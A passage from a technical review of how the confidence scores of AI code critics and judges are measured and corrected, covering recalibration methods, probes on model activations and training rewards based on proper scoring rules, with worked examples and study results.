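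The experts recorded the position of only the first fatal error, so under the matching rule a verifier that correctly named a later one might not match unless the written analysis mentioned it. The four-level score also applies to a whole review. A review that reports one real error and two invented ones gets a single score, which doesn't show how much confidence each of the three reports deserved.

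### Rare flaws and unlabelled ones

Half of the items in the hardware and Python tests were flawed by design. In Tanveer's maths test, 48% of the items were flawed, and in the programming contests every item had already failed. A mature codebase has a much smaller proportion of flaws, and the precision of a critic's flags falls as flaws become rarer.

Stated confidence wouldn't fall if fewer modules were buggy. The models Mahmud tested saw each module alone and had no indication of how many others were buggy, so changing the mix wouldn't have changed any individual score. Counting full confidence as 1, GPT-5.4's scores fell short of it by about 3.9 in total. Even if the whole shortfall came from its 33 false alarms, their mean confidence was at least 87%, and its correct flags must have averaged more than that. Its flags would therefore average at least 87% confidence at any mix of these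 modules, even at the 10% base rate, where only 27% of flagged designs would be buggy, as calculated earlier.

That calculation still uses the same small modules (6 to 134 lines). Most come from a public benchmark whose solutions may be in the models' training data, which could make correct code easier to recognise. The models did worse on the newer designs in the set, but those are also longer. This isn't enough to infer how a critic would do on a large private repository, where the base rate and the code are different.

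These tests also cannot reward a critic for finding a flaw that nobody has labelled. For example, the module that all twelve models flagged counts as a false alarm for each of them. It is one of only two false alarms for Claude Haiku 5.5, so removing this one module, whose label is disputed, would cut that model's false-alarm rate from 1.8% to 0.9%. At a base rate of 2%, the share of its flagged designs that are buggy would rise from 52% to 69%. As critics improve, errors in the answer key may account for a larger share of their apparent false alarms, so it becomes more important for an expert to check each one that remains.

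## Experiments that correct the scores of a finished model

Once people have checked a set of flags, they can use the results to correct a critic's scores without retraining the critic. They usually fit a function that converts the original score to a new one, then apply it to the score of every later flag. They need one set of checked flags for fitting and another for testing, because a flexible function can match chance patterns in the first set.

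### Four ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both adjust a score's log-odds. A score $s$ has log-odds $\ell(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single positive number $T$, chosen to make the labels as likely as possible:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell(s)}{T}\right).$$

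A value of $T$ above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and a value below 1 moves every score away from it.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope and a shift:

$$s' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\ell(s) + b\bigr).$$

Some researchers use the raw score or its logarithm in place of $\ell(s)$. Adding $b$ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^b$. Correcting for a new base rate also multiplies the odds by a constant, so $b$ is the only parameter that has to change when only the base rate has changed.

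Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of labelled flags in its bin that are real. Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It computes the share of real flags at each score and goes through the scores in increasing order. Wherever a share is lower than the one before, the method merges the two groups and recomputes the share, repeating this until the shares never fall as the score rises.

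In an invented example, a critic produced fifty flags, ten at each of five scores, and somebody checked them all. Half of the flagged flaws were real, but the mean score was 0.85.

| Real flags | Original score | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
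| 6 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.342 | 0.241 | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.644 |

The best temperature is 6.7. Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so the flags at 0.60 stay above 0.5 even though only a fifth of them are real. The mean corrected score is 0.58, still 8 points too high.

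For Platt scaling, the best values are $a = 0.586$ and $b = -1.337$. A score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, so its corrected log-odds are $0.586 \times 2.20 - 1.337 = -0.05$, which converts to a score of 0.49. The number of real flags falls only once as the score rises, from 5 at 0.80 to 4 at 0.90, so isotonic regression merges those two groups into one with 9 real flags out of 20. Histogram binning with ten equal-width bins puts 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 in the same bin, where 18 of 30 flags are real.

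All four corrections give a lower Brier score than the 0.25 obtained by assigning every flag a confidence equal to the precision. But these Brier scores were computed on the same flags used to fit the corrections, which favours the more flexible methods. Isotonic regression has the lowest score partly because it fits noise in the sample.

### Why the ranking stays the same

A function $f$ is strictly increasing if $f(s_i) > f(s_j)$ whenever $s_i > s_j$. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when $a$ is positive. The AUROC depends only on which flag in each pair has the higher score, so neither correction can change it. A programmer who has time to check only the ten highest-scored of the fifty flags would check the same ten before and after either correction.

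Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two flags, but it can create ties. Here, it merged two groups that were in the wrong order, which slightly raised the AUROC. Histogram binning lowered the AUROC because it put groups that were in the right order into one bin.

Correcting a score this way can't make it separate real flaws from false ones if it didn't already. If five of the ten flags at every score had been real, all four methods would have returned 0.50 for every flag. The corrected scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between flags.

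When the scores do contain information, a correction can improve decisions without changing the ranking. Under the invented gains and losses in the analyst's script, a flag is worth showing if its probability of being real exceeds 0.60. Forty flags have original scores above 0.60, and 23 of them are real, so showing all forty would lose 50 minutes overall. After Platt scaling, only the ten flags that originally scored 0.99 exceed the cut-off, and showing those gains 100 minutes. The team could have got the same gain by using the labels to choose a higher cut-off for the original scores, but a second team with different gains and losses can use the corrected scores without using labels to choose its own cut-off.

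### Different corrections for different kinds of code

A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses information besides the score. Two studies applied such corrections to models that write or revise code.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested 14 open models on three tasks: repairing 777 bugs, repairing 1,041 security vulnerabilities, and revising code in response to 900 review comments. They first looked for a better score to correct. A revision mostly copies existing code, so a model is nearly certain of most tokens, and averaging their probabilities can hide an uncertain token that may determine whether the repair works. For example, if 99 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and one has 0.30, the average is 0.992, but the minimum is 0.30.

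The choice of score made a large difference for bug repairs when only exact matches to the reference counted as correct. After ordinary Platt scaling, the corrected scores from average token probability all fell within the same tenth of the scale for five of the 14 models, and within two or three tenths for the other nine. Those from minimum token probability were spread over five to nine tenths. For CodeLlama 70B, minimum token probability gave an ECE of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.20, compared with a Brier score of 0.24 for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

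Platt scaling did much worse on the review comments. CodeLlama 70B had an ECE of 0.21 and a Brier score of 0.25, no better than a constant confidence score would get. This may be because the labelled examples used to fit the scaling came from a different collection than the test examples, whereas the repair tasks used the same benchmark for both. A language model had cleaned the labelled review comments, while the test examples were hand-checked and rewritten.

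Local Platt scaling replaces the single curve with several. The program converts each task and its revision into a list of numbers representing their content, reduces the list to 20 numbers, adds the original score, and groups similar cases. It then fits a curve with its own slope and shift to each group. To correct the score of a new revision, the program uses the curve of its nearest neighbour's group. If the revision resembles no group, the program uses the general curve or keeps the original score.

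Lin, Liu and colleagues report that local curves improved calibration over a single curve, most clearly for review comments, where the single curve had left the most room for improvement, and less for the two repair tasks. They tried several settings for the size and density of the groups and reported the results of whichever did best on their calibration measures. If they chose those settings using the test items, the improvement would be smaller on new code.

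Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group as well as overall. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, grouped generated programs by complexity, length and programming language. They defined these groups in advance instead of finding them in the data, and a program could belong to several groups.

Correcting scores separately for each programming language can change how flags are ranked. Suppose a critic assigns a confidence of 0.80 to 100 flags on Python code and 100 on Rust code, and 90 of the Python flags and 50 of the Rust flags are real. A single correction changes every score to 0.70, which matches the overall share of flags that are real. Separate corrections change the scores to 0.90 for Python and 0.50 for Rust, which raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.74.

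With overlapping groups, separate corrections can conflict. One method that Campos and colleagues tested adds an adjustment for each group to the score and chooses all the adjustments together to minimise the Brier score. This makes the average score right in each group but not necessarily at each confidence level. Another method checks every combination of group and score bin, corrects the one with the largest error, and repeats until the remaining errors are small enough. For a group $g$, with an error of $\Delta_{g,m}$ in bin $m$, the target is

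$$\sum_m \Pr(m \mid g)\,\Delta_{g,m}^2 < \frac{\alpha}{\Pr(g)}.$$

The right side grows as the group gets rarer, so the guarantee is weaker for rare groups. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the typical error must be below 0.045 in a group that contains half of all programs, but it can reach 0.32 in a group that contains 1%. A team that wants reliable scores for a rarely used language would have to check that language separately.

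Campos and colleagues tested three recent open models on three benchmarks, one covering 20 programming languages and another covering 40. They measured improvement with the Brier skill score, which is 0 for a constant confidence equal to accuracy and 1 for perfect predictions. Multicalibration raised the score by up to 1.03 over uncorrected token probabilities and by up to 0.37 over simpler corrections. Because the score can't exceed 1, a gain of 1.03 means the uncorrected probabilities must have scored below 0, worse than the constant confidence. Part of that gain therefore comes from correcting a very poor score, so the 0.37 is a better measure of what calibrating within groups adds.

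### What would have to change for flags

Both studies estimated whether model-written code was correct. To score flags the same way, researchers would need labels showing whether the critic described the fault correctly, and a failing test doesn't supply those. A calibrated probability for each line of code wouldn't be enough either, because a critic can point to a faulty line and describe the wrong fault.

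The minimum token probability would probably be a poor score for a flag. A critic writes in ordinary prose, and a word can have a low probability just because several others would do equally well. Lin, Liu and colleagues found a similar problem on the review comments, which allow many acceptable revisions. The minimum ranked correct revisions less well than the average token probability did. For flags, it might help to use only the tokens that carry a checkable claim, such as a line number or the value that supposedly causes a failure.

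It might help to group flags by features such as the type of flaw, the programming language, and whether the critic gave an input that triggers the failure. Jin and Chen's results suggest grouping by the last feature, since many of the false flags they studied claimed a logic error without giving an input that would show it. None of these studies tested such groups.

### Meta's linear probes

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained linear probes on a judge model's internal activations to estimate the probability that its verdict was right. The judges compared two answers to a question and chose the better one, so the probabilities apply to those choices rather than to flagged flaws.

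The probe takes the list of activations $h$ from one of the model's layers at the last token and computes a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b,$$

with any result below 0 or above 1 set to 0 or 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the Brier score, with an outcome of 1 if the verdict was right. Layers near the middle of the network worked best. The judge itself doesn't change, and the probe needs only one run of it. The prompt also asked the judge to express any doubts in words while reasoning, and the probe could pick up traces of those doubts.

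Radharapu and colleagues trained each probe on 4,000 labelled verdicts, half about which answer was correct and half about which one people preferred. On other questions from the same collection, the probes were usually much better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence or their agreement across ten sampled runs. For the six Llama and Qwen judges in the main comparison, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) on questions of correctness was between 0.018 and 0.075, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for stated confidence.

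They then tested the probes on two unseen benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Tian, Han and colleagues also used JudgeBench. RewardBench is easier and consists largely of chat and preference questions. The table gives the ECE. The J1 judges are versions fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | JudgeBench, stated | JudgeBench, sampling | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated | RewardBench, sampling | RewardBench, probe |
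|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.190 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.249 | 0.128 |
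| Llama Scout | 0.131 | 0.284 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.088 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.192 |

On JudgeBench, the probe had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for every judge except gpt-oss-20b. On RewardBench, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe for all eight judges.

Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of the questions. On average, the judges were right 67% of the time on JudgeBench and 86% on RewardBench. Their stated confidence is high on both, so it looks accurate on RewardBench, where they are right more often. The probes give more cautious estimates, which fit JudgeBench but are too low on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues add that caution is desirable where a confident mistake would have serious consequences.

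Arithmetic supports the first part of this explanation. A constant confidence of 0.90 would have an ECE of 0.23 at 67% accuracy and 0.04 at 86%. A constant confidence of 0.70 would have an ECE of 0.03 and 0.16 at the same accuracies. These constants roughly reproduce the pattern in the table, even though they contain no information about individual verdicts. The stated confidence of J1 Llama 8B behaved much like a constant. Assuming it was too high throughout JudgeBench, its mean was about 0.81 there and about 0.84 on RewardBench, while the judge's accuracy rose from 55% to 84%.

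The caution may come from how Radharapu and colleagues trained and read the probes rather than from the activations. When they replaced the Brier loss with cross-entropy, another common training loss, Llama 70B's ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.218 on JudgeBench but fell from 0.120 to 0.065 on RewardBench. In theory, both losses are lowest when the probe gives the true probability, so the choice shouldn't matter this much. One possible cause is how the researchers turned the probe's output into a confidence score. They describe limiting the raw output to between 0 and 1 and using the result as the confidence. A probe trained with cross-entropy normally outputs log-odds, and this method would treat log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.73, as certainty. If they read the cross-entropy probes this way too, those probes' overconfidence would be an artefact.

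A bigger problem with the main comparison is that the researchers used 4,000 labels to train the probe but did not use them to correct stated confidence or sampling agreement. They could have applied Platt scaling with the same labels to lower the stated confidence. The experiment therefore shows that a corrected score is better calibrated than an uncorrected one, but not that activations are a better starting point than stated confidence.

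The AUROC allows a fairer comparison because strictly increasing corrections don't change it. On JudgeBench, across the seven judges tested, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 for the probe and from 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence. The probe's AUROC was higher for six of the seven judges, but by 0.02 or less for five of those six, so most of the probe's benefit came from putting the scores on a better scale rather than ranking them better.

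Probes are also unavailable to most users of commercial models, who can't see the activations. A company that runs its own critic could use them, though a probe fitted to one project might show an offset on another, as these probes did on RewardBench. Fitting a single new shift $b$ to a few hundred verdicts from the new project would be an easy remedy to try.

### Calibrated scores that still fail

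A score can be perfectly calibrated overall and still have predictable errors. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.80 to every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but all its wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. A critic could fail in the same way if all its false flags misapplied one rule of the programming language, as some of the flags in Mahmud's hardware test did.

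Dey and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts to show what a correction can reach. Let $z$ be everything known about an item, $m(z)$ the probability of success given all of it, $q(s)$ the share of successes at score $s$, and $\tau(s)$ the corrected score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\tau(s))^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid z)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(m(z) \mid s)]}_{\text{information the score lacks}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau(s)-q(s))^2\bigr]}_{\text{error in the scale}}.$$

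Correcting the score can reduce only the last part, the error in the scale. If the model had reported 0.90, changing this to 0.80 would lower its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from information the score lacks, because someone who knew which questions involved minutes and hours could predict every outcome. For the fifty invented flags, the error in the scale was 0.132 of the original 0.342, so no function of the score could bring their Brier score below 0.210.

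Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence* that correction may not make scores more useful for deciding which predictions to accept. They fine-tuned seven code models to detect vulnerabilities in C functions and to predict defects in competition programs. They tested 13 measures of confidence or uncertainty with three corrections. To measure usefulness, they rejected the least confident predictions in steps and computed the average accuracy of those that remained.

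Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually lowered the ECE sharply. For one measure of the CodeBERT model's vulnerability verdicts, the ECE fell from 12.9% to about 2.2%, while the average accuracy of the predictions kept stayed near 0.754. On defect prediction, isotonic regression cut the ECE of a poor measure from 72.13% to 0.10%, but the measure was still much worse than ordinary confidence for choosing which predictions to keep.

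The measure of usefulness depends only on ranking, so a strictly increasing correction can't change it, as Rathnasuriya and Yang acknowledge. The experiment confirmed this but didn't test decisions based on costs, so it can't show that calibration is useless for them. In the example of the analyst's script, a correction that left the ranking unchanged turned a loss into a gain.

In Rathnasuriya and Yang's experiments, temperature scaling raised the ECE of CodeBERT's ordinary confidence on vulnerabilities from 14.6% to 20.3%. But they divided the confidence itself by $T$ instead of dividing its log-odds, so this result is weak evidence about standard temperature scaling.

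They do identify a real danger of isotonic regression, which can give many predictions the same corrected score. They call this bucket collapse. A program with a cut-off at that score must then accept the whole group, reject it, or choose among its members arbitrarily. Twenty of the fifty invented flags get the same corrected score, 0.45. Using the original scores to break ties would restore the order within each group, although a small sample may not show whether that order means anything.

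### Testing the proposed remedies

Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend choosing a cut-off on one labelled set to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below a target, then measuring that rate on another set. This directly addresses which predictions to accept, but they don't report how well such cut-offs keep the error rate below the target. Balaji's certified cut-offs failed when a verifier chose each solution from 32 candidates, so a cut-off needs testing on flags selected the same way as those a programmer will see.

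Dey and colleagues propose and test three steps. The first corrects scores for a new kind of work without using any labels from it. They train a small model on labelled items to predict correctness from detailed features, and run it on unlabelled items of the new kind. They then use isotonic regression to fit the original scores to the small model's predictions, treating those predictions as labels.

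This repair reduced the Brier score by 4.9% to 16.4% in six tests, compared with isotonic regression on the old labels. It used 500 labelled questions of the old kind and 500 unlabelled ones of the new kind. Using the small model's predictions directly did better in all six tests, so the repair is mainly useful for systems that can't run the small model on every new item. When Dey and colleagues moved to harder maths problems, the repair improved a Llama model's overall score but worsened its score on prealgebra, and it did not clearly help a Qwen model.

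Whether the repair works depends on the kind of errors the small model makes. Dey and colleagues compared three artificial predictors with the same overall error. For two, the errors cancelled out among items with the same score, and the repair was almost perfect. The third was 0.08 too high everywhere, and the repaired scores were too high by the same amount. Probes like Meta's would be risky to use for this repair, since their estimates on RewardBench appear to have been consistently too low.

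The second step decides whether to adopt a corrected score. The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, and each new labelled item increases the stake if the corrected score has the smaller squared error and reduces it if the original does. The stake after $n$ items is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(1 - \lambda \frac{D_j}{B}\right),$$

where $D_j$ is the corrected score's squared error minus the original's, $B$ is the largest possible difference, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the correction doesn't help on average, the chance that the stake reaches 20 is at most 5%. Dey and colleagues average the result over five bet sizes. In 47,400 trials on stored data, the test adopted a score that really was better in 43% of cases, compared with 15% for an older method, and it adopted no score that turned out to be worse.

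The third step is to look for patterns in the remaining errors. An auditor chooses features, such as the topic of a question, and tests whether the difference between outcome and score averages zero within the groups they define. In the example with minutes and hours, it would average −0.8 for time conversions. The audit would find this hidden subgroup only if the auditor had included a feature that identifies it, so passing the audit doesn't prove that no such subgroup exists.

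None of the three steps guarantees better decisions. In one experiment, a system accepted answers with a score of at least 0.90 and sent the rest for review. The repair lowered the highest score a Qwen model could get from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the cut-off, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero. In another comparison, choosing a cut-off on the original scores gave lower losses than choosing one on the repaired scores in 23 of 24 settings. For a single decision with known losses, it may be best to use the labels to choose the cut-off directly.

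### How many labels, and from whom

The number of labelled flags a correction needs depends on how many quantities it estimates. If 80% of the flags in a bin are real, measuring that share to within 5 points takes about 250 flags, so histogram binning with ten bins would need about 2,500. Platt scaling uses all the flags to estimate two numbers, so a few hundred can be enough if the curve it fits has roughly the right shape. Ten flags per score are far too few for flexible methods such as histogram binning, because eight real flags out of ten are consistent with a true share anywhere from 44% to 97%.

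The experiments used more labelled examples. Lin, Liu and colleagues had between 1,615 and 1,917 for each task, and Rathnasuriya and Yang had 2,732 and 5,411. Local Platt scaling allowed groups as small as 50 examples, so a group's average could be off by up to about 14 percentage points. Meta's probes have thousands of weights to fit, which helps explain why they needed 4,000 labels.

If new flags behaved like the fifty invented ones, the betting test would typically need about 60 labelled flags to accept the Platt correction. It would need many more to accept a correction that helped less.

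These figures assume independent flags, but flags on the same program tend to be right or wrong together. With $k$ flags per program and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, $n$ flags provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At four flags per program and a correlation of 0.5, 250 flags are worth about 100. It makes sense to label a few flags from many programs, and to keep all the flags from one program in either the fitting set or the test set. Precise critics need larger samples too. If 95% of flags are real, a sample of 250 contains only about 12 false ones, and those 12 provide most of the evidence about which scores go with false flags.

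Running code is the easiest way to label flags as correct or incorrect. If a critic claims that a particular input makes a program crash, a script can check the claim. Flags about security, design or mathematical reasoning usually need an expert to check them. Planted bugs provide labels only for the flags that describe them.

Programmers who use an AI reviewer label its flags as they work, by acting on them or dismissing them. These labels are plentiful, but they don't reliably show whether a flaw is real, because a programmer may ignore a real flaw that isn't worth repairing. They also cover only the flags that the system displays. If it hides every flag scored below 0.60, nobody finds out whether those scores were too low. Showing or separately checking a small random sample of the hidden flags would fill this gap.

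Language models can label large numbers of flags, but someone has to measure their error rate. When Lin, Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to clean the labelled examples for the review-comment task, they checked 50 of its decisions and found 88% correct. With so few checks, the true rate could be from about 76% to 95%. A labelling model may also make the same mistakes as the critic, and the correction would then raise confidence in the false flags that both models classify as real flaws.

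The labels also have to match the current critic. Radharapu and colleagues note that a probe may need retraining after any further training of the judge, because the activations can change. Platt scaling has a similar problem if an update or a new prompt changes how often the critic reports 0.90 or how often it is right when it does. A team can reuse the old programs and their known bugs, but it will need to run the new critic on them and check any flags the old one didn't raise.

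## Experiments that train critics or add a second check

Training can make a critic state its confidence more accurately or raise fewer false flags, whereas recalibration only changes the scale of its scores. To train a critic this way, developers need a formula that sets its reward based on its stated confidence and whether the flaw was later found to be real, but some plausible formulas reward exaggeration.

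### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a flag has a 70% chance of being real, given everything the critic can tell from the code. The critic states a confidence of $q$, and somebody then checks the flag, with $y = 1$ for a real flaw as before. If the critic loses $(q-y)^2$, the Brier score for one flag, its average loss for a flag with probability $p$ is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

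The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the loss is smallest when $q = p$. The critic does best by stating 0.70. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The logarithmic loss used in supervised training is also proper.

A reward of $1 - |q-y|$ looks similar but isn't proper. Its average is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q \quad\text{for } p = 0.7,$$

which keeps rising until $q = 1$. For a flag with less than a 50% chance of being real, it keeps rising as $q$ falls to 0.

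| Stated confidence | Average of $1-(q-y)^2$ | Average of $1-\lvert q-y\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The earlier reward for correctness alone also gave $0.3 + 0.4q$, so absolute error creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

### A reward for both accuracy and calibration

Most experiments with such rewards have trained problem solvers to rate their own answers, so they are only indirect evidence about critics. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. Their method, RLCR, gives the reward

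$$y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct.

With the squared error alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% and get a perfect score. The first term, which rewards correct answers, prevents this. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q = p$, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% still earns zero, while an honest attempt earns less than zero on average if its chance of being right is below about 65%.

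The researchers trained the model on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The same model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Its error rate was also 37%, so it must have stated nearly full confidence almost every time. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69. On six other question sets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.40 before any training.

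The training reward improved calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model trained for correctness, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

They also trained a separate verifier, a classifier that reads a problem and its solution and estimates whether the answer is right. On maths problems like those in training, the verifier and the RLCR solver had the same ECE, 0.10, but the verifier had a better AUROC, 0.78 compared with the solver's 0.67. On other subjects, the solver had the lower ECE, 0.25 compared with the verifier's 0.33. A separate verifier may therefore be the better choice if labelled examples of the same kind of work are available.

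This reward would need a change to work for a critic. If the critic received $y - (q-y)^2$ for each flag and nothing for silence, an honest flag would earn $p^2$ on average, so the critic would do best to report every suspicion, however faint. Subtracting a fixed penalty $c$ per flag would make a flag worthwhile only when $p^2 > c$. A penalty of 0.36 gives a cut-off of 0.60, the same as for the analyst's script. None of these experiments tested such a reward.

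### Whether calibration costs accuracy

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (ICML 2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict. Their proof concerns an overconfident model that is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training the model for accuracy makes right answers more common, which raises its average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering that average.

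However, the proof's calculation of how to reduce the calibration error holds accuracy fixed. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 in its right answers and 0.85 in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.89, which is 49 points too high. If its accuracy rises to 50% and both confidence levels stay the same, its average confidence rises to 0.90, but the gap falls to 40 points. When the two levels are fixed, average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy, because the levels can't differ by more than 1. The proof therefore doesn't show that learning to be more accurate makes a model more overconfident.

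A conflict is still possible in practice. Under RLCR, a correct answer with a stated confidence of 0.20 receives a reward of 0.36, while one with a stated confidence of 0.90 receives 0.99. Training then reinforces the low-confidence solution less, even though its reasoning may be just as good.

The accuracy cost has varied. Ma and colleagues tested RLCR on another small model, as did Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. Each pair of figures here is accuracy and ECE:

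| Test | Reward for correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, factual questions | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues, code | 51.4%, 0.29 | 48.2%, 0.19 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | 62.1%, 0.13 | 61.0%, 0.19 |

Training the model to state its confidence well lowered accuracy by about a point or less on maths and factual questions, and by about 3 points on code. In the maths test by Ma and colleagues, the model trained for correctness scored 60.4% when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities and 57.4% when it had to state a number. Asking for a number may therefore reduce accuracy more than training the model to state it well. In the last row, 0.13 comes from a probe and 0.19 from stated confidence, so that row doesn't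 isolate the effect of the reward.

Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, a method that rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and separately rewards the confidence for its accuracy as an estimate. Answer accuracy was 60.8% on maths and 51.5% on code, about the same as with a reward for correctness alone. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13 on maths and 0.18 on code. When the researchers removed the separation, maths accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.26. This result is better evidence for separate rewards than the proof is.

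DCPO's confidence reward uses absolute error, although a theorem in the paper assumes a strictly proper rule. The choice of training target limits the damage. The model attempts each question eight times during training, and the target blends the result of the individual answer with the share of the eight that were right. Suppose about 70% of attempts are right, the two parts have equal weight, and the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is then about 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Average absolute error is smallest at the median target, so the best confidence to report is about 0.85, which is 15 points too high. If the target were simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best confidence to report would be 1.

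If the share alone were the target, the best report would be 0.70. But every attempt at a question would then have the same target, so training would not teach the model to distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. In the maths tests, the ECE was 0.21 with the share alone, 0.14 with the individual result alone and 0.13 with the blend. This method would be hard to use for training a critic, because eight reviews of the same program may flag eight different flaws.

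### Training confidence at intermediate steps

Wang and colleagues trained a problem solver together with a probe that estimates, partway through the reasoning, whether the solver will reach the right answer. Their method is called RLCM, for reinforcement learning with confidence margin. The program interrupts the reasoning at several points, makes the solver answer several times from each point, and records the share of right answers. It counts a point as good if at least half the answers are right. The solver's reward is its score for the final answer plus a small multiple of

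$$\text{mean probe confidence at good points} - \text{mean probe confidence at bad points}.$$

On its own, this margin would favour confidences of 1 and 0, but it affects only the solver. The researchers train the probe separately on the recorded shares, using cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule. The margin should make the solver's activations easier for the probe to tell apart.

RLCM's ECE averaged 0.091 over five maths benchmarks, compared with 0.130 for a solver trained only for correctness and fitted with a probe. Accuracy was almost the same. The solver's ECE was 0.101 before either kind of training, so most of RLCM's advantage came from preventing calibration from getting worse. On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, RLCM's ECE was 0.133, entirely from underconfidence, while RLCR's was 0.065.

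Further tests used the same kind of probe and varied only the reward. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths contest, a squared-error reward at the final answer gave an ECE of 0.224. Moving that reward to the intermediate points reduced the ECE to 0.064, and replacing it with the margin reduced it only slightly more, to 0.061. The margin helped more on the 2025 contest, reducing the ECE from 0.171 to 0.123. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the intermediate points.

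### A verifier trained to rate two solutions

The Explanatory Verifier is closer to a critic. To build it, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3 8B to read a question and two proposed solutions, explain its judgment, and rate each solution from 0 to 10. The maths training set contained 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 questions, and a second stage added programming problems.

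The reward is logarithmic. The program first converts a rating $v$ to

$$\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08v,$$

so that no rating counts as complete certainty, which would make the penalty for a mistake infinite. For a solution with a 70% chance of being right, the best rating is 7.5, because $0.1 + 0.08 \times 7.5 = 0.7$. Dividing the rating by ten would give 75%, slightly too high. Any solution with at least a 90% chance of being right should get a 10, so the scale can't distinguish 90% from 99%.

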